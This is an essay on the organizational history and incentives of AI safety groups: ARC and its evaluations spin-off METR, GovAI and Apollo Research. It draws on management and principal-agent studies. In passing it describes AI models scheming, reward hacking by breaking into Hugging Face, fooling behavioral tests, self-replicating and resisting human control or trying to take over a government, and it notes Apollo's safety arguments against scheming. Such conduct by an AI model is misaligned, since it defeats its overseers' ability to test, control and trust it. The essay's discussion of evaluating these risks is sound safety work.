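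This toy model suggests that theorists and evaluators who seldom meet, as in a silo like ARC's, won't talk each other out of their different views too early, but also won't learn much from each other unless someone notices what each team has found and acts on it. At ARC that person would have been Christiano, who had two teams to look after and was one of the theorists himself.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

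Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reached a related conclusion about pay. They began with a proposal to pay teachers for their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A flat salary might then be better than rewarding the part of the job that a test can measure.

The argument needs only a little mathematics. Suppose a researcher puts effort *t*₁ into testing models and *t*₂ into theory. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance, at rates *α*₁ and *α*₂. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the employer sets the rates to maximize

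*B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − ½*r*(*α*₁²*σ*₁² + *α*₂²*σ*₂²)

knowing that the researcher will then divide the effort in whatever way pays best. *B* is the value of the work, *C* is what the effort costs the researcher, *r* is the researcher's dislike of risk, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² measure how noisy the two measurements are. If theory is nearly impossible to measure, *σ*₂² is enormous. A bonus for theory would turn the researcher's pay into a lottery, so *α*₂ should be close to zero. But *C* depends only on total effort, which means that an hour of theory is exactly as tiring as an hour of testing. Any bonus for testing alone will therefore draw all the researcher's effort into testing, and the employer may do best to offer no bonus at all.

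In an invented example, two researchers each work 40 hours a week for a flat salary, or 50 hours with a bonus for tests. Each kind of work is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours add the most value.

| Arrangement | Hours on tests | Hours on theory | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both researchers do both tasks for a flat salary | 40 | 40 | 126 |
| Both may do both tasks, with a bonus for tests | 100 | 0 | 100 |
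| One does tests with a bonus, the other does theory for a flat salary | 50 | 40 | 134 |

The second arrangement gives the employer 20 more hours of work than the first but a worse result, because nobody does any theory. Dividing the jobs solves this problem, though the table ignores the cost of the bonus and the extra hours, which could easily cancel the small gain from 126 to 134. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, even if the two workers are identical.

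Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is about dividing tasks between jobs, though, and ARC had separated the jobs by 2022, so no theorist there had to choose between working on a proof and running a phishing test. The result is therefore a good reason for the silo, but a much weaker reason for a second legal entity.

The exception is the director of a mixed organization, whose job still covers both theory and testing. Donors can appreciate a test of GPT-4 more easily than a list of rejected conjectures, so a director who needs grants has some reason to favor evaluations. Since the split, ARC's director has had only theory to offer donors. There is no evidence that Christiano favored evaluations for this reason in 2023, and he stayed with the theorists when the teams separated.

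Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure, because it can't use pay to keep the employee focused on that job. By that standard, ARC's current arrangements look odd, since Christiano has one of the least measurable jobs in AI safety but also has roles in government and at the OpenAI Foundation. However, the model assumes that people don't care which task they do, and someone who takes on a project he expects to fail presumably cares a lot.

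### Separate teams under one leader

*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004), a management study of 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations by 15 business units, recommends something between a merger and a split. The new venture has its own staff, methods and culture, but its leader stays closely involved with the company's senior managers. More than 90% of the 15 projects with this structure reached their goals, compared with a quarter of the projects inside the ordinary hierarchy and none of the four independent teams that worked without support from the company's managers.

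Four teams is a small sample, and companies may have given the recommended structure to their more promising projects. The projects that changed structure partway through are better evidence. Of the eight that switched to the recommended structure, seven improved substantially. Of the three that switched away from it, two got substantially worse.

One of their cases looks a lot like ARC Evals. In 1995 the newspaper *USA Today* started an online news service with outside staff on a separate floor. The newspaper's executives saw the service as a competitor and shared little with it. It ran short of cash and lost talented people. Its head wanted to spin it out completely, but the publisher, Tom Curley, decided that it needed closer ties to the newspaper, and in 2000 he replaced the head. He kept the newspaper, website and television staff apart, but had their leaders meet every day and tied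 executives' bonuses to the results of all three. The company stayed profitable through the collapse of the internet boom, and the website contributed to its profits.

ARC Evals already had its own staff and methods, and it shared a leader with the theorists. O'Reilly and Tushman's evidence implies that ARC should have kept it and strengthened that shared leadership. METR has instead grown quickly on its own, probably because it lost so little by leaving. ARC Evals needed engineers, contractors and access to models, none of which the theorists could supply, whereas the newspaper's website relied on the paper's stories every day.

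ARC's funding also differed from that in O'Reilly and Tushman's cases, where an established business pays for a risky new venture. Theory was ARC's original project and the riskier one, while many donors wanted to fund the newer evaluations work. A shared organization might have helped the theorists if the evaluators' success had brought in money for theory, but donors who had specifically chosen to fund evaluations would probably have objected.

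The argument for sharing an organization fits ARC Evals' first year much better. ARC could then employ the team's staff, sponsor their visas and lend them Christiano's reputation. A host is most useful to a project that has no reputation or donors of its own, and by late 2023 ARC Evals had both. If incubation was the main benefit of sharing, the team left at about the right time.

### What theorists and evaluators can offer each other

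A more lasting reason to stay together would be that people who define a danger and people who measure it improve each other's work. In a 2022 job notice for the Alignment Research Center, Barnes sought a researcher who could do both, turning abstract stories about risk into concrete measurements. She suggested the job to people who liked conceptual alignment research but wanted to ground it in predictions about current and near-future models.

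Her team did this kind of thinking itself, without the theorists. The theory evaluators need is mostly about what would count as a good argument that a model is safe, which is quite different from ARC's mathematics of neural networks. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes an example from its tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo had identified three possible arguments that a model is safe: the model can't reason its way to a scheme, it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or the company's safeguards would contain it. Tests then showed that several leading models could scheme, so Apollo gave up the first argument as a general defense and started designing tests for the second. It revised its concepts and measurements together within a few months, which is easier when the same people work on both.

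ARC's theory may matter more to evaluators later. While it was still part of ARC, ARC Evals noted that once a model could replicate itself, people would need a different argument for its safety, based for example on strong security that restricts what the model can do or on a demonstration that the model is aligned. METR is now close to that point, since it can no longer rule out a small rogue deployment. ARC hopes to make the second kind of argument possible, so the two organizations have more reason to talk in 2026 than they had when they separated. However, ARC has nothing for METR to use yet, and if it ever does, they won't need to share an organization to exchange ideas.

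Christiano doubts that theorists would learn much from the evaluators' findings. Seeing how current methods fail might inspire better ones, but he writes in *Returning to ARC* that he "wouldn't bet on it." One model might try to hack into Hugging Face to earn a reward in training, and a later one might try to take over the American government. He thinks the later model could be doing much the same thing with more ability, so the earlier failure may contain few new clues. If he is right, ARC's theorists lost little when the evaluators left, except perhaps some warning of how fast AI was improving.

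Christiano also argues that detecting misalignment is of limited use without a remedy. Suppose METR found good evidence that a company's newest model would resist human control. The company could push its existing methods harder, but those methods might already have reached their limit. It could also stop and wait. Christiano thinks a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, and less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He expects people to spend much of any time they gain on immediate threats. The delay would be far more useful if someone had already worked out part of an alternative.

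Apollo Research had made a similar point from the evaluators' side when it launched in 2023. Its founders didn't think their approach alone could produce safe AI. They hoped good tests would turn a problem humanity has one chance to solve into one it could attempt many times. More attempts help only if people have something better to try, which theorists might supply. Theorists, in turn, are unlikely to persuade a company to change course without evidence about its own models. Christiano calls detection important because it could motivate such changes and provide a basis for regulation.

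So theory and testing are each more valuable when the other exists. That is a reason to fund both, but it has little bearing on whether they should share an employer. If METR publishes an alarming result, ARC can work on a response without being part of the same organization.

### GovAI's departure from Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) similarly left the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2021. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that FHI looked for neglected topics, showed that researchers could make progress on them, and spun them off once they were established. ARC seems to have had no such policy when it took in Barnes's project.

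GovAI had a more specific reason than growth to leave Oxford. It said that its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and that the center's place at the university depended on his position there. GovAI had already considered the benefits of being a nonprofit, including much lower overheads. After leaving, it reported more freedom in hiring, fundraising and starting new programs. ARC's evaluators probably gained less of this freedom, because they were leaving a small nonprofit rather than a university.

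The legal change had little effect on GovAI's working ties. When it relaunched, GovAI kept its mission and most of its research, and stayed in the same building as FHI. Its acting director still led FHI's AI governance team. Independence also allowed Dafoe to help lead GovAI while working for DeepMind, which Oxford had forbidden. A reader of the first announcement asked how an organization co-led by a DeepMind employee would handle research on regulating AI companies. METR's remaining ties to AI companies raise a similar question, which leaving a host organization does not resolve.

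FHI closed in 2024 after increasing trouble with university bureaucracy, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive*. GovAI carried on, and its *Annual Report 2025* records its largest group of year-long visitors and a new London office. GovAI's survival is the most useful part of the comparison for ARC, whose central bet may fail. If ARC then decided to close, METR could continue as before. ARC's leaders could also make that decision on the merits of the research, without dozens of evaluators' jobs depending on it.

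### Apollo Research's combination

Apollo deliberately combined the two kinds of work. From the start, it had one team for behavioral tests and another for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool any behavioral test, so they thought evaluators would eventually have to look inside the models. They planned to merge the two approaches once interpretability was ready for the most advanced models. ARC's teams never had a joint plan like this.

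By December 2024 the combination had produced some results. Apollo Research had found that simple tools for reading a model's internals could help detect deception but weren't reliable enough to use alone. A more ambitious project to break a network down into simple working parts had so far dealt only with toy models. Apollo was looking for a large donor for its interpretability work, and its leaders complained that fundraising was taking time from research and management.

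Apollo's interpretability team left in 2025. Lee Sharkey, who had led it, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* that Apollo had decided to "double down" on evaluations. He said everyone agreed this was right, although it left his team "a bit in the lurch." He and two colleagues moved to Goodfire, an interpretability startup that had raised $50 million. Apollo kept testing and lost the slower research, the reverse of what happened at ARC. Both combinations lasted only about two years.

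Apollo's next steps complicate what looks like a clear case of March's quick returns crowding out exploration. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose. It cited growing demand for its work and set up a separate team to sell safety products. You would expect customers and investors to push it further toward quick results. Yet Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks basic research on whether and why future models will scheme ahead of evaluations, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo says this research also leads to better tests.

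Apollo's new basic research is much closer to testing than its interpretability work was. Its researchers study how real models behave as training changes, so they and the evaluators can use the same models and often the same experiments. Few of the ARC theorists' experiments would have been useful to Barnes's team, whether or not the two groups shared an organization.
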